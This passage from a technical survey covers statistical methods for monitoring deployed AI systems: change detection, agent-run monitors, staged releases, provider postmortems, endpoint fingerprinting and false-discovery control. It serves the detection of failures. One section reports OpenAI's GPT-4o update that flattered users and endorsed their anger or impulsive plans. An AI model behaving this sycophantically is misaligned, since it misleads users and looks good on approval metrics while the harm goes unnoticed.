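Zhang and colleagues' method monitors a stream of traffic and requires a *loss* for each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the answer is. It raises an alarm when the average loss since monitoring began exceeds the normal level by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in both figures. The bound on the average is a confidence sequence, which gives the stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In their experiments, however, they set this limit at 25%, which is high for a production service.

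The researchers used one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. In one test, a small Qwen model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 they added questions it could not answer. The true average loss passed the limit at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used the human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 supplying the machine labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 with the weakest judge. In an image test, the loss passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with machine labels and 800 without them. A method that used no labels from current traffic raised no alarm in that period.

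Machine labels therefore helped modestly. They can even slow detection, because at full weight they widen the possible range of each estimate from [0, 1] to [−1, 2], and the bounds have to allow for the wider range.

The method also averages over the whole history, which is a more serious problem for long-term monitoring. Suppose the loss suddenly rises by three times the tolerance after a year of normal operation. Even with perfect data, the average would not pass the limit for another six months. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief problems. An operator who needs faster alarms could restart the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

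The requirement for a bounded loss is easy to meet when a conversation either fails or does not. It is harder when the operator wants to track something with no obvious maximum, such as the money an agent loses. The operator would then have to cap the loss, and the monitor would treat all losses above the cap alike.

Even with a bounded loss, rare failures require many labels. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which uses only the range of the loss, would require about 1.5 trillion labelled conversations to put a 95% upper bound on the normal rate within 1 per million of the estimate. The betting bounds that Zhang and colleagues use for their own method would require far fewer because rare failures have a small variance, but still millions.

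### Monitoring a single agent run

Other researchers apply the same mathematics to one run or answer at a time. What they call false alarms are therefore false flags.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, called a verifier, to score an agent's work after every step. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. The method calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio is high enough. With the exact ratio, 1/α would be a valid threshold. But the method has to estimate the ratio from past runs, and errors in the estimate can break Ville's guarantee.

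They therefore set the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs and choose a threshold that few such runs would exceed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, they compared four methods with the permitted false-positive rate set at 40%:

| Method | False-positive rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
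| Estimated ratio, a variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold set from data | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratio with a simpler monitor that flags an answer as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, set using labelled examples. On mathematics problems, the e-valuator caught more wrong answers, but when the simpler monitor caught one, it did so earlier, after about half the steps. The e-valuator version with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its permitted false-positive rates of 5% and 10% on answers from a Mistral model.

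Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite for speed. At a permitted false-positive rate of 30% on mathematics problems, their method stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. Part of the disagreement may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late, rather than missing them, can appear slower.

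The verifier mattered more than the choice between these methods. At a permitted false-positive rate of about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of wrong answers with a specialised verifier, but about 50% when they used the answering model's own confidence in its words instead. On harmful text, a detector trained for the task caught nearly all cases. A general safety model, tested on a different dataset, caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks.

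Both groups assume that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so a change in the agent or its users can invalidate the threshold. The false-positive rates they permit are also far too high for screening all the traffic on a large service. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred labelled runs sufficient in their experiments. With the same method, an operator would need about 10,000 successful runs to set a threshold that guarantees a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 1.5 million for 1 in 100,000.

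## Detecting a change after a model update

The charts and tests described so far allow for a change at any time. But many changes result from the operator releasing a new version of the AI system, so the operator knows the date. The operator can then keep the old version running for some users and compare the two versions over the same hours.

If a computer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, a weekend, a busy week of news or an influx of new customers affects both groups equally. In a before-and-after comparison, any of these could look like an effect of the update. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) illustrates this with Abraham Wald's example of comparing the precision of two guns on a gusty day. Firing both at the same moment means the wind affects them equally.

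### Comparing two failure counts

Suppose the old version handles n₀ million conversations and fails μ₀ times per million, while the new version handles n₁ million and fails μ₁ times per million. If both counts follow Poisson distributions, then for a given total number of failures, the number that come from the new version follows a binomial distribution. Each failure comes from the new version with probability

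θ = n₁μ₁ / (n₀μ₀ + n₁μ₁)

When the old and new versions get equal traffic, the probability θ that a given failure came from the new version is 1/2 if they fail equally often and 2/3 if the new one fails twice as often. The operator is in effect testing whether a coin is fair, with each failure counting as one toss.

Let θ₀ be the new version's share of failures if nothing has changed and θ₁ its share after the increase the operator wants to detect. For 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing only for an increase, the number of failures needed is approximately

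[(1.645 · √(θ₀(1 − θ₀)) + 0.84 · √(θ₁(1 − θ₁))) / (θ₁ − θ₀)]²

Detecting a doubling of the failure rate requires 54 failures in total across the two versions. If the old version fails once per million conversations and the new one fails twice, the operator needs 18 million conversations on each version. The operator would conclude that the new version is worse if at least 34 of the 54 failures came from it. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual chance of a false alarm is 4% and the power is 77%.

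Smaller increases take far more traffic. These figures are for the hypothetical service, with its 100 million daily conversations split equally between the versions and an old failure rate of 1 per million:

| New failure rate per million | Failures needed | Conversations per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 5.6 million | 3 hours |
| 2 | 54 | 18 million | 9 hours |
| 1.5 | 150 | 61 million | 29 hours |
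| 1.2 | 750 | 340 million | 1 week |
| 1.1 | 2,700 | 1.3 billion | 26 days |

If failures come in bursts of four, the operator needs 54 bursts instead of 54 failures, which takes 72 million conversations per version.

Even with random assignment, the comparison can still be biased, because the two versions may write differently and the detector may make more errors on one style than on the other, as AI judges did on Fiedler's biology questions. Reviewers should therefore check flagged conversations from both versions without knowing which version produced each one, and read some unflagged conversations from both.

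### Releasing in stages

Software companies usually try a new version on a small portion of traffic before exposing more users to it. Engineers call this a canary release, and Google's *Canarying Releases* describes doing it for each change.

On the hypothetical service, a trial on 1% of traffic gives the new version a million conversations a day. With an equally large comparison group on the old version, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 18 days. The operator can cut this to about nine days by comparing the trial with all the remaining traffic, because that traffic gives a much more precise estimate of the old rate.

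A small trial doesn't reduce the harm from a doubling of the failure rate. With equal groups, the new version causes about 18 extra failures before the operator has enough data, whether those 18 million conversations take nine hours or 18 days. A small trial does reduce the harm from severe faults, because failures continue while people react. If the new version fails 1,000 times per million conversations and reviewers need a day to confirm the first failures, a release to half the users causes 50,000 failures in that day, while a release to 1% causes 1,000.

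An operator who doesn't want to wait 18 days can spend one day at each of several stages. The last column shows the smallest increase that the operator would detect with 80% power, comparing the new version with the rest of the traffic:

| Share of traffic on the new version | Failures expected in a day if nothing has changed | Increase detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.5 times the old rate |
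| 10% | 10 | 2 times |
| 50% | 50 | 1.6 times |

Passing the 1% stage is weak evidence that a new version is safe. Each stage also adds a chance of a false alarm, so if the false alarm rate is limited to 5% per stage, a harmless update has up to a 15% chance of being held back. Lowering that limit to 1% raises the traffic needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 18 million to 29 million conversations per version.

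### Stopping a bad release early

A sequential test can also compare two versions. Lindon and Malek, who developed their test at Netflix, look only at which version produced each event. They prove that each version's expected share of events does not depend on how traffic and usage vary over the day, provided that the variation changes both versions' event rates by the same factor. The operator can therefore compare the versions without modelling evening peaks or weekends. The proof also covers unequal splits. A new version that receives 1% of traffic should cause 1% of failures if nothing has changed, and about 2% if its failure rate has doubled.

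In one Netflix trial, a fault in a new version of the app stopped some videos from playing. The test counted successful starts in both groups and detected the shortfall in less than a second. Lindon and Malek estimate that the fault would have affected about 60% of devices. Detection was fast because successful starts are very common and the drop was large. Any test would take longer to detect a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

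Even so, continuous checking can detect large increases quickly. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service compares two groups of 1% each, bets that the failure rate has doubled, and raises an alarm when the bet has grown 20-fold, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. On average, this sequential test detects a tenfold increase in about 30 hours and a doubling in about 18 days, roughly as long as the fixed test takes. If the operator ends the trial after 18 days, the sequential test catches only about 60% of doublings, while the fixed test catches 80%.

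The operator can apply the same test to user complaints. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*, by Lindon and Kallus, is about customer support calls and crash reports. A related paper, *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024), describes a large streaming company's trial of code meant to speed up playback. A bug in the code crashed playback instead, and the difference in support calls between the two groups became significant almost immediately. Complaints are often vague, but they still count as evidence if the operator records which version each complainant was using.

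Operators should also check that the random assignment works. In a Netflix example, a bug changed an intended split of 10%, 40% and 50% between three groups to 10%, 30% and 60%. A sequential test detected the incorrect split after 144 assignments, which would let engineers fix the bug before wasting much of the experiment.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The faults worsened the models' answers for several weeks.

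| Fault | Began | Known extent | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Deployment began on 4 September |
| A server setting inserted wrong characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
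| A compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. That is plausible, because if a misrouted request were ten times as likely as any other to draw a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise complaints by only 7%. Misrouting 16% of requests would more than double them.

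The jump followed a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across servers. Complaints spiked that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. Users had very different experiences because a user whose request reached the wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message.

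Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. The compiler bug had also existed before August, but a workaround had hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

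Comparing similar short requests by server type could have isolated the routing fault without diluting its effect. Comparing old and new model versions would not have isolated it, because both types of server ran the same model. Operators therefore need to record the server, settings and software behind each conversation, and treat a change to any of them as an update. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports.

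### Three product changes in 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so the program would not appear frozen while the model was thinking. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

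The reasoning and memory changes overlapped for 12 days, and the word limit came later. Anthropic does not give traffic shares, but explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. As in 2025, the company had trouble distinguishing early reports from normal variation in feedback.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. That is a little overstated for the reasoning change, since Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company underestimated how much users would mind.

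The memory bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by employees because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The word limit passed several weeks of testing, but later one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops of that size are easy to miss. If an update lowers the share of tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%, detecting the difference with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm limit takes about 3,000 independent tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

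Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. A soak period would help catch a bug like the memory bug, which appeared only after an hour's inactivity, so a trial lasting a few minutes could not have found it, however many users took part.

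Outsiders also found evidence of a decline. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match the causes it identified. Developers can measure the order in which an agent researches and edits in every session, so this measure can provide evidence of a change much sooner than a count of rare failures.

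### An update that users preferred

Random comparison can also favour a worse version if the operator measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

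OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, the small group given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy.

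A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also use those ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the test was poorly suited to revealing that the training had made the model too agreeable.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about 24 hours to finish. The problem was easier to notice than Anthropic's routing fault because the new model had reached all GPT-4o users in ChatGPT.

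OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. An operator can similarly name a few failures that would stop a release and count them separately from user satisfaction.

### Updates the operator does not control

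Many companies build applications on models that another company runs. The provider can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters without changing the model's name, and the application's operator may learn of the change only when answers get worse.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to help identify the configuration that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations from six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated ones meant to refer to a fixed version, was stable enough to identify a single configuration. An operator therefore cannot assume that the system behind a dated name is unchanged, although a new code does not show that the model's behaviour has changed.

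The operator can instead send the model the same prompts regularly and compare its answers over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), does this with prompts where two or more words are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice for the first word of its answer. The researchers set the model's randomness to its minimum, which normally makes it pick the top choice, but on these prompts it still alternates between the tied words. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

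If a model is equally likely to answer a prompt with either of two words, three answers to that prompt will all match 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts, the three answers will match on every prompt in about 1 in 1,000 checks. An operator who checks every hour would see this about nine times a year, so a single such result is not enough to show that the model has changed.

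Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts and three answers per prompt. Their method detected changes they had deliberately made to small models with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only the answers reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers offer models, once a day for 23 days. They looked only for shifts with at least four stable days on each side, and found eight. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The researchers tentatively linked two others to another redirection. The remaining five may have been real changes, but without confirmation from the providers, the study cannot establish a false-alarm rate. The method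 needs tied prompts, which they found on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes by comparing whole distributions of short answers. Each check uses 800 requests, and the system adds up evidence over successive checks with the same kind of betting argument as a sequential test. In controlled trials, it detected a different model, a newer version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, the setting for randomness.

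Tests like these detect changes quickly, but they do not measure whether failures have become more common. In an application with 100,000 conversations a day and one failure per million conversations, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about three months after a change, even with a precise estimate of the old rate. A prompt-based test can give the operator an early reason to rerun safety evaluations and have people read more conversations. The operator usually can't run the old and new versions side by side because the provider has already replaced the old one, so any change in the failure rate could also be due to differences in season or users.

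### When the detector changes

An update to the detector can look like a change in the AI system. Suppose the hypothetical service has 100 failures a day and its detector catches 60% of them, so reviewers confirm 60. A new detector that catches 90% raises the confirmed count to 90, almost four standard deviations above the old baseline. The chart raises an alarm although the AI system has not changed. A new policy or new instructions for reviewers can have the same effect.

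The operator can measure how a new detector changes the failure count by running it alongside the old one on the same conversations. Suppose that over ten days reviewers confirm 600 failures found by the old detector and 900 found by the new one, with 580 found by both. The new baseline should then be 1.5 times the old one. The standard error of that ratio is about 0.04. It would be twice as large if the detectors had run in separate ten-day periods, because chance variation in the number of failures would then affect each count separately. If the operator has already switched off the old detector, it can run the new one on the conversations the old one scored, provided it kept them.

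It is less clear what to do with the baseline after an update to the AI system. Leshin and colleagues' monitor adopts the latest set of answers as its new baseline whenever it detects a change. This works well for dating changes, and in the controlled trials the monitor reported each change only once. But at one provider of the Kimi K2 model, the monitor reported a change at almost every check, so it never had a stable baseline. The operator of a monitor for such an endpoint needs a baseline that includes the normal variation between checks.

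Resetting the failure-rate baseline after every update can hide a gradual increase, just as continually updating the baseline can. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by 10%, the final rate is 2.6 times the original. Detecting any one of those increases would take 26 days with traffic split in half, so most would pass a shorter trial. The operator therefore needs to compare the failure rate with a fixed limit here too.

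A new version's baseline is very uncertain at first. After a trial of 18 million conversations with about 18 failures, the standard error is 24% of the estimated rate. Until more data arrives, the operator can keep the old version's baseline on the chart if the detector and the reviewing rules haven't changed.

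## Controlling false alarms across many failure categories and user groups

An operator usually watches many failure rates at once. With 50 failure categories and 40 user groups (defined by language or product, for example), there are 2,000 streams of counts. If the operator tests every stream at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about 100 will raise a false alarm in each round. Even if each stream has a control chart that averages only one false alarm a year (an average run length of 365 days), the charts together will average between five and six a day.

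Charting only the overall total would avoid this problem but hide changes in small groups. Suppose the hypothetical service's 100 daily failures occur at the same rate in every group, and the rate then triples in a group with 1% of the traffic. That group's failures rise from 1 a day to 3, but the total rises only 2%, from 100 to 102. The expected excess reaches three standard deviations in a little over two days in the group's own count, but takes 225 days in the total, because the other 99 failures a day add only noise.

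### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests in a round. The Bonferroni correction limits this rate by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the rate at or below 5% across 2,000 streams, the operator raises an alarm only when a stream's p-value is at most 0.000025.

This works no matter how the streams depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the streams tend to rise and fall together, the true error rate is below 5%, and the operator gives up more sensitivity than necessary.

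The correction can greatly reduce sensitivity. For a stream that averages 4 failures a day, an uncorrected 5% test raises an alarm at 9 or more failures, and the corrected test at 15 or more. If the true rate triples to 12 a day, the chance of an alarm on any one day is 84% without the correction and 23% with it.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator who can afford to investigate some false alarms may prefer to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. (The share counts as zero when there are no alarms.) Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995:

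1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of k/m times the chosen false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and raise an alarm for that stream and every stream with a smaller p-value.

Here are ten invented p-values with a chosen rate of 10%:

| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
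| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no | no |

The fourth stream raises an alarm even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fifth stream's p-value is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would raise only the first two alarms.

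*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains the procedure as an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If nothing had changed in any of the ten streams, a cutoff of 0.047 would produce 0.47 false alarms on average. The cutoff gives five alarms, so the estimated share is 0.47/5, or 9.4%. Raising the cutoff to 0.080 would add one alarm and increase the estimate to 13%, which is too high.

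A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over all the alarms, so the operator can't tell from it which ones are false. Suppose 100 of 2,000 streams have really changed, and the p-value cutoff for an alarm is 0.005. Of the changed streams, 85 have p-values below 0.001 and 10 have p-values between 0.001 and 0.005. The 1,900 unchanged streams add about 2 false alarms in the lower range and 8 in the upper one. About 9% of all the alarms are false, but the share is 2% in the lower range and 43% in the upper one.

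Dependence between streams matters more for Benjamini-Hochberg than for Bonferroni. As Xu and Ramdas explain in *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a particular form of positive dependence. Streams that rise together during a busy week of news may meet this condition. But if reviewers assign each failure to exactly one category, a rise in one category can lower the count in another, which is negative dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.2 for m = 2,000 streams. In the table, it would leave only the first two alarms.

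Even when the guarantee holds, dependence makes the actual share of false alarms vary more. A fault in the detector might cause 40 false alarms in one day after weeks without any.

### Tests that never end

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but monitoring keeps producing new ones. Running it separately each day limits the expected share of alarms that are false within each day, but not over the year. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a 10% limit still permits false alarms on one such day in ten.

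*Online* procedures determine the result of each test as it arrives, when the number of later tests is still unknown. The simplest one starts with an error budget of, say, 5% and allocates a smaller part of it to each successive test, so the total never exceeds 5%. This controls the family-wise error rate, but later tests have almost no chance of raising an alarm.

In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed letting the operator earn back some of the budget with every alarm. Each alarm increases the total number of alarms, so the operator can tolerate more false ones without exceeding the permitted share. LORD++, an improved version of a procedure called LORD, sets the p-value limit for test t at

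α(t) = w·γ(t) + (α − w)·γ(t − τ₁) + α·[γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

Here α is the chosen false discovery rate, w is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the indices of the tests that have already raised alarms. The schedule γ is a decreasing sequence that adds up to 1 and determines how fast the procedure uses up each amount.

With α = 10%, w = 5% and γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), the first test has a limit of 2.5%, and the hundredth has a limit of 0.0005% if no earlier test raises an alarm. An operator who tests 50 categories after every model update would run the hundredth test after the second update. An alarm at that point would bring the next limit back to about 2.5%. Robertson and colleagues recommend schedules that fall more slowly, but a long period without alarms still uses up nearly the whole budget, a problem known as "alpha-death". After a run of real alarms, the budget can instead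 grow so large that weak evidence is enough to raise the next alarm, and false alarms cluster. One remedy is to give old alarms less weight.

*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a procedure that uses the budget more slowly by estimating how much of it goes to tests where nothing has changed. A test with a p-value below a set level, often 0.5, uses none of the budget. This helps when real changes are common. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON detected more real changes than LORD++ only when over about 5% of tests involved one, a high share for a service that is usually stable.

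Robertson and colleagues also applied these procedures to 172,328 tests of whether disabling a gene changed a trait in mice, in the order in which the laboratory results arrived:

| Procedure | Effects found |
|---|---|
| No correction | 35,575 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to all tests at once | 12,907 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 |
| Budget spent and never earned back | 795 |

The table shows how cautious each procedure is, but not how accurate, because nobody knows how many of these effects are real. Online procedures do worse when there are few tests. For example, in a trial of seven prostate cancer treatments, Benjamini-Hochberg identified two as effective and LORD++ identified none.

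The guarantees also depend on how the tests are related. According to *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021), earlier proofs for the ordinary false discovery rate required independent p-values. Under a weaker condition, the procedures control a modified rate, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. Tests of the same users in overlapping weeks are unlikely to be independent.

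Xu and Ramdas's procedure, e-LOND, works under any dependence. It replaces the p-value with an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, such as the final sum held by a gambler who bets against the baseline. Test t raises an alarm when its e-value reaches 1/α(t), where

α(t) = α·γ(t)·(number of earlier alarms + 1)

The proof requires no assumption about dependence because it only adds expected values, and the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. *e-GAI* (2025) develops e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON.

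The drawback is that later tests take longer to raise an alarm. With the same γ and a false discovery rate of 10%, the first test needs an e-value of 20, and the hundredth needs 101,000 if there have been no earlier alarms. When the failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per million, reaching 20 takes about 8 million conversations on average, and reaching 101,000 takes about 30 million. Nine earlier alarms would reduce the hundredth test's average wait to about 24 million conversations.

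### Watching many streams at once

The procedures above treat each test as finished once it has a result, but a chart keeps running. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes the conflict this creates. Charts with a finite average run length eventually raise a false alarm, so if nothing has changed, an operator who waits for the first alarm and reports it has a false discovery rate of 100%.

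Limiting the false discovery rate at each time fixed in advance can still leave a high chance of a false alarm at some point during monitoring. In one simulation of 100 streams that never changed, a method with a 5% limit at each fixed time raised a false alarm within 400 time steps in 91% of runs. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that a limit can hold whenever the operator chooses to report, if later bets start with less money. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews other strict methods, whose thresholds rise over time. Both approaches can take longer to detect changes that come late.

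As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas let the permitted error grow in proportion to how long the operator expects to monitor. They keep an e-detector (the combined value of bets started at different times) for each of K streams. Their procedure sorts the e-detectors from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), and raises an alarm for the top r streams. The streams need not be independent, as long as each e-detector remains valid when the operator can see all the other streams.

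To keep the false discovery rate at 10% for any report within a year, an operator with 2,000 streams and daily counts sets α to 0.1/365. The threshold for a single alarm is then 7.3 million. If nothing changes, the average time to the first false alarm in any stream is at least ten years, whereas separate charts would produce several false alarms a day. Detection is slower, though, and a rise from 1 to 3 failures a day takes roughly 12 days to detect, compared with 5 for a separate e-detector that guarantees at least a year between false alarms. If 40 streams change together, the threshold for each falls to 182,500 and the delay falls to about 9 days.

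*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) introduces SHEREF, which limits the false discovery rate at each fixed time. In the paper's simulation, 50 of 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps if nothing changes | Steps needed to identify 80% of the changed streams |
|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 68 |
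| SHEREF | 6% | 68 |
| Dandapanthula and Ramdas's procedure | 3% | 77 |
| The same e-detectors with a Bonferroni threshold | 3% | 112 |

SHEREF looks best here partly because the change came early, at step 101, when its rising threshold was still low.

All these methods identify the streams that changed. An operator who only wants to know whether something has changed can usually raise the alarm sooner by adding up weak evidence from many streams. Halme and Koivunen found that the best way to combine streams depends on how many are affected. Methods that discount weak signals were fastest when one stream in 100 changed. When the same amount of evidence was spread over many streams, the advantage shifted towards the James-Stein estimator, which pulls the estimates for all streams towards a common value.

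### Borrowing strength from other groups

A *hierarchical model* uses the same idea to estimate failure rates in small groups. It assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common average, and it learns from all the groups how much they vary. Suppose a group's expected count is E, based on the average rate, and reviewers find x failures. If x follows a Poisson distribution and the ratios of the groups' true rates to the average follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/a, the best estimate of the group's ratio is

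(x + a) / (E + a)

With a = 4, true rates typically differ from the average by about 50%. A group with 4 failures where 1 was expected has an observed ratio of 4, but the model's estimate is 1.6. A group with 400 failures where 100 were expected has the same observed ratio, but its estimate is 3.9. The model also gives probabilities for individual groups, which a false discovery rate does not. The small group has a 22% chance of a true rate more than double the average, while the large group's true rate is practically certain to be that high.

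Shrinkage therefore removes most of the extreme values that small groups produce by chance, but it also delays the discovery of real problems in those groups. If the failure rate triples in the group with one failure a day, the typical estimate is 1.4 after one day, 2.4 after ten and 2.8 after thirty. The probabilities are only as good as the assumption that the groups resemble each other. The model discounts evidence of a fault most heavily when the fault affects a single language and leaves the other 39 groups unchanged.

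### Searching a tree of categories

Failure categories often form a tree. "Harmful advice" may contain "medical advice", which contains "wrong doses" and "missed emergencies". The *tree-based scan statistic* tests every category at every level and corrects for having tested them all. Drug and vaccine researchers apply it to diagnosis codes, which also form a tree. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration use a version that also searches over time.

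For each branch, the method compares the observed count c with the expected count E. In the simplest Poisson version, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an increase is

c · ln(c/E) − (c − E)

and zero if c is no higher than E. Suppose three related categories each have 16 failures where 10 were expected. In each one, the count is about 5 times as probable with a 60% increase as with no change. For the branch that contains all three, with 48 failures where 30 were expected, the ratio is about 95.

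The computer records the highest value anywhere in the tree, then simulates thousands of data sets in which nothing has changed and records the highest value in each. If 0.5% of the simulated maxima are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.005. Because each simulation repeats the entire search, the p-value needs no further correction for the number of categories or for the overlap between a branch and its parts. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* used this Poisson version with a limit of 0.05.

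The version that searches over time looks for clusters of diagnoses in the days after a vaccination. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* explains that this method compares different periods in the same person's life, so lasting differences between people, such as chronic illness, cannot distort the result. Researchers also don't have to specify in advance when a side effect would appear.

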